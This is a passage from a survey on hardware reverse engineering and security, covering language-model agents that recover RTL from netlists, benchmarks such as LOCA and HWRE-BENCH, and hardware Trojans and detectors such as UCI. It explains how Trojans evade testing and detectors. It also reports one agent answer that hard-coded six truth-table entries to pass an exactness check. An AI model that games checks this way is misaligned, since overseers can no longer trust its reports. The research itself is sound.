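The new algorithm has little practical bearing on existing locks. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it amounts to exhaustive search on every input that could fit in a computer's memory. Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) predicts that no version of it will ever outperform the methods used in today's solvers.

Many locks have never been evaluated with a common test. *Toward Efficient Evaluation of Logic Encryption Schemes* (2019) notes that designers often tailor a scheme to one type of attack and measure its strength in their own way. Hu, Beerel and Nuzzo add that researchers usually test on small circuits and report the time needed to recover the key, and they propose a uniform measure. A lock can be correctly proven to resist the SAT attack and still be vulnerable to an attack that the proof did not consider.

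### Why hidden circuits left traces

Anti-SAT makes each query uninformative by keeping its output at 0 for almost every input. This is also its weakness, because a wire that almost never changes is unusual. Hardware Trojans with rare triggers have the same property. SFLL-HD avoided a removable lock, but it needed a circuit to recognise certain inputs, and that circuit could remain visible in the netlist. Both designs protected against queries, but the attacker also had the circuit's complete structure.

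These attacks depended on knowing what to look for. Yasin and colleagues had the published design of Anti-SAT, and skew alone did not always distinguish the lock from ordinary logic. An analyst who didn't know which scheme a chip used would have a harder search. Analysts have also had more success finding added circuitry than recovering missing information. If they have neither a working chip nor reliable knowledge of what a camouflaged gate does, several functions may fit the netlist equally well, and there may be no trace of which one is right.

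## Recovery by language-model agents and the test of understanding

An equivalence check can prove that a recovered description behaves exactly like a netlist, but it can't show that the description explains anything. An analyst could describe the four-bit counter from the first section as `count + 1`, or transcribe its six gates as RTL code. Both descriptions pass the check, but only the first shows that the circuit counts.

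This became a practical problem when researchers began to give netlists to language models. A language-model agent can run programs and act on the results, so it can keep correcting its code until a proof succeeds, without identifying a single word or operation in the circuit. Researchers have therefore added other tests. Some measure how much more compact the description is than the netlist, or whether it helps a reader answer questions about the circuit or change it. Others require something that nobody can copy from the netlist, such as a driver for an undocumented device.

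An early attempt shows why the choice of test matters. In *Gate-Breaker*, Faruque, Jamieson and colleagues (2025) gave a language model the whole netlist at once and asked for RTL code. They accepted code that passed simulation with a test program for the original design, and scored it by how closely its structure resembled the original code. Simulation can miss errors on rare inputs, and someone studying an unknown chip has neither the test program nor the original code.

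### How LOCA recovers a design

*Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents*, from November 2026, presents a program called LOCA that needs only the netlist and the function of each type of gate. The researchers removed every name, including those of the chip's inputs and outputs, and reduced the logic to simple gates. LOCA then works as follows:

1. Ordinary software groups related flip-flops, such as the bits of a register. It keeps separating flip-flops that have different enable signals, connections or dependencies on other groups until the groups stop changing.
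2. For each group, the software extracts a cone containing all the logic that determines the group's next values. It splits cones of more than 600 gates, but keeps related pieces such as an adder's carry logic together.
3. A separate agent rewrites each cone as compact RTL code, without seeing the rest of the netlist.
4. A formal checker tries to prove that the code is equivalent to the cone. If it finds a counterexample, the agent can try again up to twice. If every attempt fails, the original gates stay in place.
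5. Other agents combine the proven pieces into modules and remove repeated logic. LOCA rejects any change that the checker can't prove correct.
6. A script selects the proven version with the fewest operators, and the checker compares it with the original netlist.

A model's mistake can therefore make the result less compact but not wrong. Step 5 is necessary partly because cones overlap. A gate that feeds three registers can appear in three cones, and three agents may describe it differently.

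The researchers measure compactness by counting Boolean operators (AND, OR, XOR and NOT):

R = 1 − (Boolean operators in the answer) / (Boolean operators in the netlist)

The counter's netlist has six such operators. A copy of it has an R of 0%, and `count + 1` has an R of 100%. The researchers call a run a lift if the checker proves the result equivalent and R is above 60%, so a lifted description of the counter can keep at most two of the six operators. They set the threshold before the main runs.

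An answer can also reach an R of 100% by hiding logic in a table. For example, a table that lists the next value for each of the counter's 16 states contains no Boolean operators. The researchers never showed the models R or the threshold, and they checked the answers for logic hidden in this way. In proven LOCA answers, table entries and similar constructs came to at most 9% of the netlist's gate count. Counting every kind of operator instead of only Boolean ones barely changed the comparison with other methods.

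### Results against whole-netlist prompting

The main comparison covers 21 pairs of a model and a design. LOCA lifted the design at least once in 17 pairs, while the standard prompt, which gives the model the whole netlist, did so in six. LOCA succeeded in 88 of 119 runs (74%), and the standard prompt succeeded in 7 of 152 replies (5%). The table shows some of the pairs, along with b15, which the researchers tested with an earlier version of LOCA and left out of the main count. Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 are Anthropic models, and Haiku is the cheaper of the two. GPT-6.1-sol is an OpenAI model.

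| Design | Gates | Model | Whole netlist: lifts / replies | LOCA: lifts / runs | Median LOCA cost |
|---|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| b10, a controller | 111 | Haiku 5.5 | 0/13 | 0/10 | $0.28 |
| b10, a controller | 111 | GPT-6.1-sol | 0/3 | 3/3 | $1.03 |
| sasc, a serial interface | 882 | Haiku 5.5 | 0/13 | 9/10 | $0.71 |
| simple_spi, a serial interface | 1,151 | Sonnet 5.5 | 2/4 | 3/3 | $5.80 |
| serv, a small processor | 1,648 | GPT-6.1-sol | 0/3 | 3/3 | $5.89 |
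| systemcdes, a DES cipher | 3,375 | Sonnet 5.5 | 0/3 | 0/3 | $5.15 |
| b15, part of an Intel 80386 | 20,794 | GPT-6.1-sol | 0/3 | 1/2 | $25.22 |

A LOCA run involves many model calls and many proofs, so comparing it with a single reply favors LOCA. The researchers also gave a Haiku agent the whole netlist, the same checker and a budget equal to the median cost of a LOCA run. Across seven designs, the agent lifted the design in 3 of 21 sessions, while LOCA succeeded in 62 of 70 runs. The prompt reconstructed from Gate-Breaker succeeded once in 75 replies on the same designs. It produced 46 answers that were proven correct, but 43 of them kept more than half of the netlist's Boolean operators and so were close to copies.

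LOCA's advantage is smaller with better models. On five designs not used in development, Haiku succeeded in 20 of 25 LOCA runs (80%) and 20 of 50 whole-netlist replies (40%). GPT-6.1-sol succeeded in 14 of 15 LOCA runs (93%) and 34 of 50 whole-netlist replies (68%). Future models may need less help dividing up netlists of this size (520 to 656 gates).

### Where to cut the netlist

LOCA might succeed simply because small tasks are easier. To test this, the researchers had Sonnet work on b05 (890 gates) and b11 (1,235 gates) after cutting them in four other ways:

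- Balanced partitions, which have few wires between pieces of about the same size as LOCA's cones, gave results close to copies of the gates.
- Unbalanced minimum-cut partitions and clusters found by the Leiden method, a refinement of the Louvain method, produced no lifts in 12 runs. Every result was correct, but R was never above 30%.
- Separate cones for single flip-flops, tested only on b05, gave an R of 33% to 49%.

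With grouped cones and a proof for each, Sonnet lifted b05 in five of six runs and b11 in all three. The researchers attribute this to each cone containing the complete next-state logic of related bits. An agent can more easily recognise an adder and replace it with a plus sign when it sees the whole adder than when it sees half of it mixed with half of something else. This supports the earlier argument that dense connection is a weak guide to function, although the evidence comes from one model and two circuits.

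The proofs also mattered, since Sonnet lifted only one of nine small designs when it received the cones but no check on each rewrite. Overlap between cones caused trouble too, because it can lead agents to duplicate logic. Sonnet avoided this in the experiment on b05 and b11 by working through the cones one after another. The final version of LOCA, whose agents work in parallel, lifted b05 in one of three runs and b11 in none.

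### Recall or analysis

Most of the test circuits are public, so a model might recognise one and write the code from memory. The researchers ran the agents without web access and screened more than 23,000 tool calls, finding none that reached files outside its task. These checks don't rule out recall from training, so the researchers also altered some designs.

One test changed the behaviour of the serial interface sasc in four places. Given the whole netlist, Sonnet had lifted the original in four of five attempts, but it returned copies of the gates in all five attempts at the altered version. This suggests that its earlier successes came from memorised public code. Haiku with LOCA lifted the altered version in all three runs.

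Haiku gave the opposite result on an audio interface called ss_pcm. It lifted the whole netlist in 10 of 10 replies, and did equally well after the researchers changed the circuit's behaviour in four places. When they changed how the registers encoded their values but not the circuit's behaviour, it succeeded in only 1 of 10. Haiku had apparently been relying on repeated structure in the registers rather than memory. LOCA lifted every version in all five runs.

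### Reading and editing the recovered code

The researchers then tested whether compact code is easier to use. They gave Haiku a 105-gate controller, b09, in 42 proven versions ranging from the netlist to the designer's code, and asked 19 questions about the circuit's behaviour. Accuracy was 44% for versions with R below 20%, and 82% to 87% once R reached 40%. With the designer's code it was 79%. Compression therefore seems to help, but increasing R beyond about 40% made little difference.

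They also asked Haiku to make the same small change to the netlist and to the lifted code of two other designs. Haiku made the change correctly in 10 of 10 attempts on the lifted code and 7 of 10 on the netlist. If both were equally easy to edit, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in five. Both experiments used a language model as the reader, so neither shows how much the code would help a human engineer.

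### Exact answers that explain little

*RTLREX* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) describes an agent for circuits without flip-flops and scores correctness separately from explanation. An answer is correct if it is exact, and it counts as an explanation if it expresses the computation in multi-bit words or fields rather than single bits. Given 100 complete truth tables from a contest, the agent produced exact code for all of them, but only 80 answers met the second standard. The other 20 were bit-level formulas. Nobody had labelled the truth tables, so some of those 20 may have no compact description.

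The same model without the specialised tools produced 81 exact answers, of which 74 met the second standard. One of the rejected answers computed the function with ordinary arithmetic and then replaced the result for six inputs. It matched the whole truth table, but the six replacements were taken from the table and did not follow from a general rule.

The agent can also design experiments to answer a specific question. On one netlist, its first attempt failed the check, so it tested sums of two inputs on either side of a boundary. A sum of 511 contributed 511 to the output, but a sum of 512 contributed −512. The circuit was therefore storing the sum as a signed 10-bit number, which can't go above 511. After the agent corrected its attempt, the proof succeeded.

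Tang and colleagues recovered exact, high-level code for all 30 netlists in another contest set. The largest computed a sum of 13 products and had 91,584 gates, more than four times as many as LOCA's largest lift. Yet Haiku failed in every run on b10, which has only 111 gates. Gate count is thus a poor measure of difficulty, because a large block of arithmetic may have a one-line description and a small controller may consist mostly of special cases.

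Circuits with memory are harder to prove correct because the checker has to consider sequences of inputs. The largest circuit that LOCA's final version lifted had 4,909 gates, and it succeeded in one of four runs. The 20,794-gate result came from the earlier version and needed a script to reorder the declarations in the code. That circuit is about a twentieth the size of the OpenTitan netlist that HAWKEYE searched. The tests covered only circuits with a single clock.

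### Tasks that a copied netlist can't solve

In HWRE-BENCH, also from November 2026, Zhou and colleagues approach the problem by changing what the agent has to deliver. The benchmark has five tracks:

- **Extract:** recover a netlist from a layout. This is the only track where a netlist is an acceptable answer.
- **Abstract:** write general code from several versions of a design and make it work for sizes the agent hasn't seen, or write new microcode for a programmable circuit.
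- **Audit:** find defects that the researchers have planted in a circuit.
- **Interoperate:** write a driver for an undocumented device.
- **Modify:** repair a defective circuit or change its wiring.

Before accepting a task, the researchers submit the extracted netlist in a wrapper as an answer and require it to score zero. Software benchmarks need a similar precaution. In *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026), agents must rebuild a program from its executable file and documentation, and Zhou and colleagues note that the benchmark blocks answers that merely wrap the original.

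The pilot study used three original designs, four tasks and two agents. Of 148 runs, 101 were valid. The other 47 ended because of a crash, a test-environment failure or, in seven cases, a safety filter that stopped the model. The table gives results on unobfuscated designs. In the audit tasks, an agent had to write a test program that accepted the correct design and rejected the defective ones.

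| Task | Agent | Passed / valid runs | Pass rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Audit from netlist, long instructions | GPT-6.1-sol | 6/9 | 67% (35–88%) |
| Audit from netlist, short instructions | GPT-6.1-sol | 3/5 | 60% (23–88%) |
| Audit from layout | GPT-6.1-sol | 2/4 | 50% (15–85%) |
| Audit from netlist, short instructions | DeepSeek-flash | 2/5 | 40% (12–77%) |
| Audit without netlist or layout | GPT-6.1-sol | 5/14 | 36% (16–61%) |
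| Repair of a defective netlist | DeepSeek-flash | 4/6 | 67% (30–90%) |
| Driver from layout | GPT-6.1-sol | 1/2 | 50% (9–91%) |

The intervals are so wide that the pilot could detect only very large differences. The agents' methods are more informative. With the long instructions, GPT-6.1-sol spent 33% of its tool calls analysing the netlist's structure. The short instructions moved the specification to a separate file, described the circuit as a black box and asked for a reference model. With these, structural analysis fell to 2% of calls, with no detectable change in the pass rate. The agent wrote its own model from the specification and compared it with the netlist in simulation.

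Passing the audit therefore requires understanding what the circuit should do, which is what an auditor needs, but not how it is built, even though a copied netlist scores zero. The percentages are approximate because the researchers classified tool calls with simple rules and haven't compared the results with human judgments. They expect the abstract and interoperate tracks to reveal more about structural understanding, but the pilot included no abstract tasks and only two valid runs of an interoperate task.

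Agents failed mostly on rare behaviour. Of the 29 failed audits of one design, agents missed at least one hidden defect in 26 and wrongly rejected the correct circuit in four.

Zhou and colleagues also describe a case that their rules would exclude. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 only the layout file of an accelerator for softmax, a function that turns a list of numbers into positive weights that add up to one. The circuit had about 1,900 gates, and the file contained no internal names. In under ten minutes, the agent extracted the netlist, corrected an error in its extraction, identified the main steps of the calculation and wrote RTL code. The code matched the original on every output for more than 250,000 simulated clock cycles. A copied netlist would also have passed this test, so the better evidence that the agent understood the circuit is that it identified steps such as the search for the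 largest number and the final normalisation.

### Rebuilding a circuit from its pins

*ChiProgramBench* (Gou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 18 simulated circuits, ranging from 3,700 to 648,400 cells, without giving them a netlist to copy. The agents chose the signals on a circuit's input pins and observed the outputs. Within six hours, they had to submit a new netlist that matched the original at every clock tick in a set of hidden tests. In the black-box setting, the agents were told which pins carried clocks and resets, and how any external memory worked, but the other pins had no meaningful names. In the guided setting, they were also told the circuit's purpose and the role of each pin.

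In each setting, 51 of 324 trials (15.7%) passed every test. Most of the black-box successes came from two of the six models: Claude Opus 5.5, which passed in 21 of its 54 trials, and GPT-6-Astra, which passed in 20 of 54. Guidance didn't raise the overall number of full passes, but it helped on a few circuits. With guidance, GPT-6-Astra rebuilt a 256,200-cell accelerator in all three trials.

The agents often identified a circuit correctly but failed to reproduce it. In 183 of the black-box trials, the agent named the specific type of circuit and used that knowledge, but its reconstruction passed every test in only 44 of them. In one trial, Claude Opus 5.5's reconstruction of a network interface failed 25 of 169 tests because it mishandled one special address, 255.255.255.255. The agent had tested similar addresses but not that one.

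The hidden tests are finite, so passing them all is weaker evidence than a proof. Gou and colleagues add that agents may have remembered the public designs behind the tasks. The benchmark also only tests whether an agent can reproduce a circuit's behaviour, because the required answer is itself a netlist.

### Obfuscated and locked netlists

Obfuscation that preserves a circuit's function did little to stop these agents. *Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents* reports four failures in 39 runs, three of which occurred because a safeguard halted the run when a generated name matched a forbidden pattern. Zhou and colleagues found no significant effect of obfuscation in their pilot, but on the repair task DeepSeek-flash fixed an average of at least 7.5 of the 8 defects with or without it, which left little room for a difference to appear. They also found that standard clean-up and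 simulation could match nearly all the internal register bits in the obfuscated netlists to their original signals.

In eight LOCA runs on circuits with XOR and XNOR locks, every result was proven equivalent to the locked circuit, including its key inputs, but none recovered the original design. GPT-6.1-sol was much better at guessing the keys than the Claude models, which were right in 6 of 150 replies. An attacker can't confirm a key by checking whether replies agree, since Haiku gave the same wrong key all ten times for one lock. Giving GPT-6.1-sol the recovered code instead of the netlist improved its guesses on one set of locks and worsened them on another.

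Other researchers have tried language models against more advanced locks. ASP-DAC's *Conference Program* (2026) includes what Higashi and Nakai describe as the first language-model attack on logic locking. They broke K-Gate Lock, a multi-key scheme that resists the SAT attack. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hardware Vulnerability Discovery*, a student project, Geist asked several models to review a lock called SCONE, in which other researchers had already found a weakness. Gemini 3.6 reconstructed the published attack almost completely, but another language model graded the results, and Gemini may have seen the attack in its training data.

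A model can answer an important question about a circuit without producing a readable description of it. *Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents* tested circuits with locks that add extra states and hold the circuit in reset until it receives a secret sequence of four or eight inputs. LOCA with Haiku lifted the locked circuits to RTL in 7 of 18 runs. When the researchers gave Haiku the netlist and asked directly for the sequence, it was right in 52 of 60 replies.

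All of LOCA's proofs assume that the analyst knows what each type of gate does. For the 43-gate circuit with false labels, the researchers tried the correct interpretation and eight alternatives to see whether the correct one would produce more compact code. It did, but the difference was about as large as the variation between repeated runs. Sonnet also produced compact code from wrong interpretations, and the checker could prove that code equivalent to the circuit under the same wrong interpretation.

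## What a hardware Trojan is and why testing misses it

A hardware Trojan is a change someone makes to a chip to harm its users. Checking a chip for one requires finding out whether the chip does anything it shouldn't, but not fully explaining the design. *A2* (Yang, Hicks and colleagues, 2016) divides such an attack into a trigger, which monitors wires and stored values for a rare condition, and a payload, which acts when the condition occurs.

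Collins (2007), in *DARPA "TRUST in IC's" Effort*, a set of slides from the US military's research agency, gives a small example. A comparator checks whether the data on a group of wires equals a fixed value, and an XOR gate combines the result, T, with a signal called WE. If WE is the write-enable signal of a memory, which controls whether the memory stores the data, the added circuit computes:

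```
T   = 1 if data = fixed value, otherwise 0
WE* = WE XOR T
```

The memory receives WE* instead of WE. T is nearly always 0, so the memory usually works normally. When the data matches the fixed value, the memory stores data it should ignore or ignores data it should store. The XOR gate works as it does in a simple logic lock, with the trigger in place of the key bit. In a second example on the slides, T is always 1, so the Trojan has a payload but no real trigger.

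Bugs, vulnerabilities and debug features can have the same effects as a Trojan. A bug is a designer's mistake. A vulnerability is any weakness that an attacker can exploit, such as power use that reveals a secret key. A debug feature is circuitry that the manufacturer adds to test chips or investigate failures, and often leaves out of the manual. A debug feature unlocked by a secret code has a trigger and a payload, like a Trojan. A Trojan differs from all three in its designer's intent, which no analysis of the gates can establish.

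### A disputed finding in a military-grade chip

In 2012, Skorobogatov and Woods reported an undocumented way to access the ProASIC3, an FPGA with military and industrial customers, in *Breakthrough silicon scanning discovers backdoor in military chip*. Actel had launched the chip in 2005, according to eeNews Europe's *Microsemi tackles FPGA security worries*. Actel said in its documents that nobody could read a customer's design back out of the chip because it had no circuitry for doing so.

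The researchers tried undocumented commands on the chip's test port and found one that required a 128-bit key. They extracted the key in about a day by measuring the chip's power use with equipment of their own design. They estimated that standard equipment would have needed about 2,000 years. The key let them read out the customer's design and rewrite protected memory. They also said the same key worked on all ProASIC3 chips and three related product families.

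Skorobogatov and Woods called this a "backdoor" and argued that it was deliberate, because it was part of the chip's security scheme and Actel's design software contained traces of it. *Backdoor Found (Maybe) in Chinese-Made Military Silicon Chips* (Schneier, 2012) reproduces the reply from Microsemi, by then the manufacturer. Microsemi said the key related to an internal facility for factory testing and failure analysis, that it disabled this facility in all shipped chips, and that nobody could enter it without the customer's passcode. The researchers answered that the passcode gave this protection only if the customer also programmed a special fuse, which Microsemi did not tell customers about. The researchers could also extract the passcode.

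After an early draft leaked, some reports claimed that a Chinese factory had inserted the circuitry. In *Latest news on my Hardware Security Research*, Skorobogatov denies that the researchers ever made this claim and adds that Microsemi later confirmed they had found the factory test interface.

The test interface has a trigger (the key) and a payload (access to the design), and its manufacturer built it on purpose. But Skorobogatov and Woods define a backdoor as undocumented access, which does not require malice, and the published evidence doesn't show that anyone meant to harm customers. The interface is therefore better described as an undocumented test feature that created a serious vulnerability than as a Trojan. Comparing the chips with Actel's design files would not have warned customers, because the circuitry was part of Actel's design.

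### How long a random search takes

Functional testing applies inputs to a chip and compares the outputs with the expected ones. If a Trojan is triggered only by one particular 64-bit value, random testing takes 2<sup>64</sup> tries on average to hit it, about as many as a brute-force search for a 64-bit locking key. The table shows the average time for triggers of different widths, at a billion tests per second.

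| Trigger width | Average number of tries | Average time |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 8 bits | 256 | 0.26 microseconds |
| 16 bits | 65,536 | 66 microseconds |
| 32 bits | 4.3 billion | 4.3 seconds |
| 48 bits | 2.8 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 3.3 days |
| 64 bits | 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 585 years |

An hour of testing at this speed has about a one-in-five-million chance of setting off the 64-bit trigger. It would almost certainly set off the 8-, 16- and 32-bit triggers, so ordinary testing is a defence against Trojans that act often, provided that the payload causes a visible error. An attacker can easily avoid detection by using a longer trigger, because each extra bit adds only a little circuitry and doubles the tester's work. The attacker already knows the value that sets off the trigger, so they don't have to search for it. *Stealthy dopant-level hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues,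 2014) describes an earlier demonstration in which one specially written network packet gave an attacker complete control of a processor.

Manufacturers choose tests that exercise as many of the design's gates as possible to find manufacturing defects, rather than relying on random inputs. These tests work poorly against a Trojan added at the factory because, as Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues point out, its gates are missing from the netlist that the test program uses, so no test targets them. Using test circuitry to load chosen bits straight into the flip-flops doesn't help much either, since the tester still has to guess which of the 2<sup>64</sup> values to load.

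Some payloads never produce a wrong output. For example, a Trojan can leak a key through small changes in the chip's power use, and a test that only compares outputs will not detect it.

An equivalence check could find the 64-bit value without a long search, because a SAT solver can derive the value from the gates. But the check requires the suspect circuit's netlist and a trusted netlist to compare it with. Whether the defender has both depends on who inserted the Trojan.

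### Who could insert a Trojan

A golden reference is a trusted design file or chip that a defender uses for comparison. *Metrics for TRUST in Integrated Circuits* (Wilt, Meitzler and DeVale, 2008) describes the general situation, in which a design is trustworthy up to some point and then passes through a step that an adversary may control. Afterwards, the defender compares the result with the last trusted version.

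| Where the change happens | Last trusted version | What the defender can compare with it |
|---|---|---|
| In a design block bought from a supplier | The specification | The supplier's code or layout |
| In a design tool | The RTL code | The netlist that the tool produces |
| At the factory | The layout file | The finished chip |
| In an FPGA's configuration | The netlist | The bitstream |

Defenders are in the weakest position when the supplier of a design block inserts the Trojan, because they have only a specification to compare the block with, rather than a trusted circuit. The specification lists what the block should do but rarely everything it shouldn't. Collins (2008) adds in *Trust in Integrated Circuits* that many purchased blocks contain "unused" functions, so extra circuitry is weak evidence of a Trojan.

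A malicious design tool is easier to check in principle, because the defender has the RTL code, but Collins considers the design stage perhaps the hardest of all. Commercial tools check that a circuit does everything in the specification, but in general they don't check that it does nothing else. The tools' own code is also secret and millions of lines long, and some tools contact their maker's computers while they run. One partial remedy is to process the design with tools from different companies and compare the results.

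The factory works from the layout, and the defender can keep a copy to check the chips against, but comparing a file with a physical object is difficult. Wilt and colleagues note that factories also make harmless changes, such as adding metal to improve manufacturing, which the comparison has to ignore. A trusted chip would be a more convenient reference, but someone has to check that it has no Trojan. The standard way is to image it layer by layer, which destroys it. The defender must then assume that the remaining chips are the same, but an attacker may have altered only a few of them.

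The defender also has to check every design separately, even after a good record. Wilt and colleagues observe that an adversary may leave many designs alone and change only one that is worth the risk.

### Changing transistors without adding gates

A larger trigger is harder to set off by accident but easier to find by inspection. Two research projects looked for ways to avoid this trade-off.

Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues altered a circuit without adding anything to it. A transistor's behaviour depends on dopants, which are small amounts of impurities in the silicon. By changing the type of dopant in parts of a few transistors, a factory can make a gate permanently output 0 or 1. The wires and transistor outlines stay as they are in the layout file, so ordinary images of the chip match it.

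The researchers applied this to a random number generator based on the one in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. The generator produces 128-bit numbers, often for use as cryptographic keys, by encrypting the contents of internal registers. The Trojan fixes all but n of the bits in those registers. Someone who knows the fixed bits has only 2<sup>n</sup> possibilities to try instead of 2<sup>128</sup>. With n = 32, that is 4.3 billion, which a fast computer can search in seconds. The numbers still look random to everyone else because the encryption scrambles them, and they passed a standard set of statistical tests.

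Intel's design also tests itself each time it starts, by comparing a 32-bit checksum of its output with a stored value. The researchers showed that an attacker can choose the fixed bits so that the checksum still matches. Intel had left out the usual test access to protect the generator's secrets, which made this self-test the main check for defects. The Trojan is always active but escapes testing because nobody can recognise a wrong random number by looking at it.

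That depends on an unusual circuit. A gate stuck at 1 in an adder would soon give a wrong sum. Yang, Hicks and colleagues say more generally that functional tests are more likely to catch these Trojans because it is difficult to build an elaborate trigger by changing only existing transistors. They also say that an analyst can find altered doping by removing the chip's layers and imaging all of it with an electron microscope.

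Yang, Hicks and colleagues instead made the trigger very small. Their design, A2, adds as little as one gate containing a capacitor, which stores electric charge. The capacitor gains a little charge each time a chosen wire changes value and leaks charge between changes. In normal use, the wire changes too rarely for the charge to build up. A program written to activate the trigger can make the wire change rapidly until the capacitor fills. The payload then sets the flip-flop that decides whether a program has full control of the processor.

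The capacitor replaces a digital counter. An equivalent trigger made of ordinary gates needed 91 cells. A2 is also hard to find by simulation, because digital simulators cannot represent a partly charged capacitor, and simulating the electrical behaviour of a whole processor is impractical.

The team had a processor manufactured with the Trojan in it. The attack worked on all ten chips they tested, at six temperatures from −25 to 100 °C, and a range of ordinary test programs did not trigger it. A2 took up less than 0.08% of the chip's area and delayed the chosen wire by about 1.2 picoseconds, in a clock cycle of 4,000 picoseconds. This is good evidence that a factory could build such a Trojan. But the team knew their own design in detail, and someone at a factory would first have to recover enough of the netlist from the layout to find a suitable wire and the right flip-flop.

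### DARPA's TRUST programme

In 2005 a US defence advisory board warned about the military's dependence on chips made abroad. Defense Industry Daily reports that the Pentagon issued the first contracts for a three-year programme called TRUST in late 2007. According to Collins, one government team acted as the adversary, another produced test chips and software, a third defined the measurements, and contractors including Raytheon tried to find the changes.

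According to *TRUST*, DARPA's summary of the programme, any change to a chip counted as something to detect, whether or not it was a Trojan, so the programme did not have to judge intent. This suits a defender with a golden reference, but it would not have flagged the ProASIC3's test interface, which was in the original design.

Wilt and colleagues list the targets for the first year. A team had 480 hours of human and machine time to examine a chip with 100,000 transistors. It had to detect 90% of the changed transistors, or 80% if the change came from the design stage, and could wrongly flag at most one transistor in 1,000. Because these rates are per transistor, a successful method could still raise dozens of false alarms on a clean chip. Wilt and colleagues calculate that a team could flag 87 good transistors out of 100,000 and still show, with 90% confidence, that it had met the false-alarm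 limit.

The choice of unit also affects which methods score well. Collins imagines a chip with a million transistors, two of which are malicious. One test examines single transistors, finds one of the two and wrongly flags four others, for a detection rate of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 0.0004%. A second test shows that a 2,048-transistor adder containing both malicious ones doesn't work properly. Its detection rate is 100%, but its false-alarm rate is 0.2%, twice the first-year limit. An engineer might well find the second result more useful.

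The targets were to become harder in each of the three years, with more transistors and less time. DARPA's summary does not report whether any team met them. USC Viterbi's *Good Chip, Bad Chip, Evil Chip* (2011) says the successor programme, IRIS, would use results and infrastructure from TRUST, but TRUST could have produced useful tools without meeting its detection targets.

### Alleged cases

One of several suspected cases involves an Israeli air strike on Syria in 2007. SecurityWeek's *New Technique Detects Hardware Trojans* describes speculation after the strike that a "kill switch" in commercial microprocessors had disabled Syrian radar. No public evidence has established this.

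In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese agents had added tiny chips to server circuit boards made for the American company Supermicro, and that Apple and Amazon were among the companies affected. All three companies firmly denied it, and American and British security agencies said they had no reason to doubt the denials by Apple and Amazon. Bloomberg stood by its report, but no one is known to have publicly produced one of the chips. The reported attack, if it happened, added a component to a board rather than changing the inside of a chip, and a defender could look for it by comparing the board with its drawings.

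Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues wrote in 2014 that nobody had yet reported a hardware Trojan in practice, and SecurityWeek also says there are no proven examples. As of late 2026, there still appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a Trojan inserted in a production chip. This is only weak evidence that none exists, since a good Trojan is hard to find and a government that found one might keep it secret. With no confirmed cases to study, researchers have had to test their detection methods on Trojans that they or their colleagues designed, which may differ from those a hostile government would build.

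## Searching a netlist for malicious logic without a trusted reference

A company that buys a design block usually has no trusted netlist to compare it with. Sturton, Hicks and colleagues point out in *Defeating UCI* that nobody can call even a single AND gate benign or malicious without knowing what the circuit is supposed to do. Programs that search for Trojans therefore look for measurable signs, such as logic that the circuit rarely uses. This is a reasonable place to look because a Trojan's trigger has to stay inactive during testing. But ordinary circuits also contain rarely used logic, and an attacker who knows what a program measures can design a Trojan to evade it.

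### UCI: logic that has no effect during testing

Hicks, Finnicum and colleagues (2010) introduced unused circuit identification (UCI) in *Overcoming an Untrusted Computing Base*. The method uses the tests that engineers already run on a design. Hicks and colleagues show that an attacker can easily evade the simplest version of this idea, which flags any line of RTL code that the tests never execute. In their example, two multiplexers, X and Y, each select between a good value and an attack value, and a third selects between X and Y.

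| Control bits | X | Y | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | good | good | good |
| 01 | good | attack | good |
| 10 | attack | good | good |
| 11 | attack | attack | attack |

Tests that use only the first three settings execute every line of the code, yet the attack value never reaches the output.

UCI lists every pair of wires in which data can flow from the first to the second. It then simulates the tests and drops a pair as soon as its wires carry different values. In the example, X differs from the output when the control bits are 10, and Y differs from it when they are 01. The good value never differs from the output, so that pair stays on the list. UCI flags the logic between that pair because a plain wire in its place would have passed the same tests.

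BlueChip, a system built by Hicks and colleagues, replaces the flagged logic with a wire and adds a circuit that detects when the original logic would have behaved differently. Software then carries out the processor's instruction by other means. A false alarm therefore slows the processor somewhat, but no engineer has to check each flag. The researchers put three Trojans into Leon3, an open-source processor, and BlueChip stopped all three. In two cases, the processor could also carry on working after the attempted attack.

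A year later, Hicks and another of UCI's inventors were among the researchers who defeated it. Sturton and colleagues had a program build small circuits systematically and keep those that hid some behaviour but gave UCI nothing to flag. The smallest one had two multiplexers. Its ordinary inputs are a and b, and its trigger inputs are t and u:

```
h = t if u = 1, otherwise a
y = b if a = 1, otherwise h
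```

y equals a AND b unless t and u are both 1. When t and u are both 1 and a is 0, y is 1 instead of 0. Four tests that never set off the trigger are enough to make every connected pair of wires differ at least once. For example, when a is 1 and the other inputs are 0, h is 1 and y is 0. After those four tests, UCI has no pairs left.

The search found 2,317 such circuits, which computed 75 different functions. Limiting the types of gate did not help the defender, since the search found examples for every pair of gate types it tried, and even for circuits made only of NAND gates.

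Sturton and colleagues then put a larger circuit of this kind into Leon3. It gave a program full control of the processor after a chosen instruction ran twice in a row. The altered processor passed the official certification tests for its instruction set. UCI at first flagged wires that stayed idle because no existing test used the chosen instruction, but it did not flag the Trojan once the researchers added a test that did. An attacker who knew the tests could have avoided this problem by choosing an instruction already in them.

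More thorough testing also makes UCI less likely to flag a Trojan, because each extra test can only remove pairs from the list. Extra tests are more likely to set off the Trojan by accident, but a long trigger makes that chance negligible. Sturton and colleagues attribute the problem to using tests as the only description of correct behaviour. No practical set of tests covers everything a processor can do, so being unused in testing is not the same as being malicious.

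### FANCI: inputs that rarely matter

FANCI, a program from 2013, needs no tests. Waksman, Rajendran and colleagues, in *A Red Team/Blue Team Assessment of Functional Analysis Methods*, explain that it looks for wires that feed other wires but rarely change them. It measures this with a control value. For a wire w that feeds a wire v, the control value is

CV(w, v) = (rows of v's truth table in which flipping w changes v) / (all rows)

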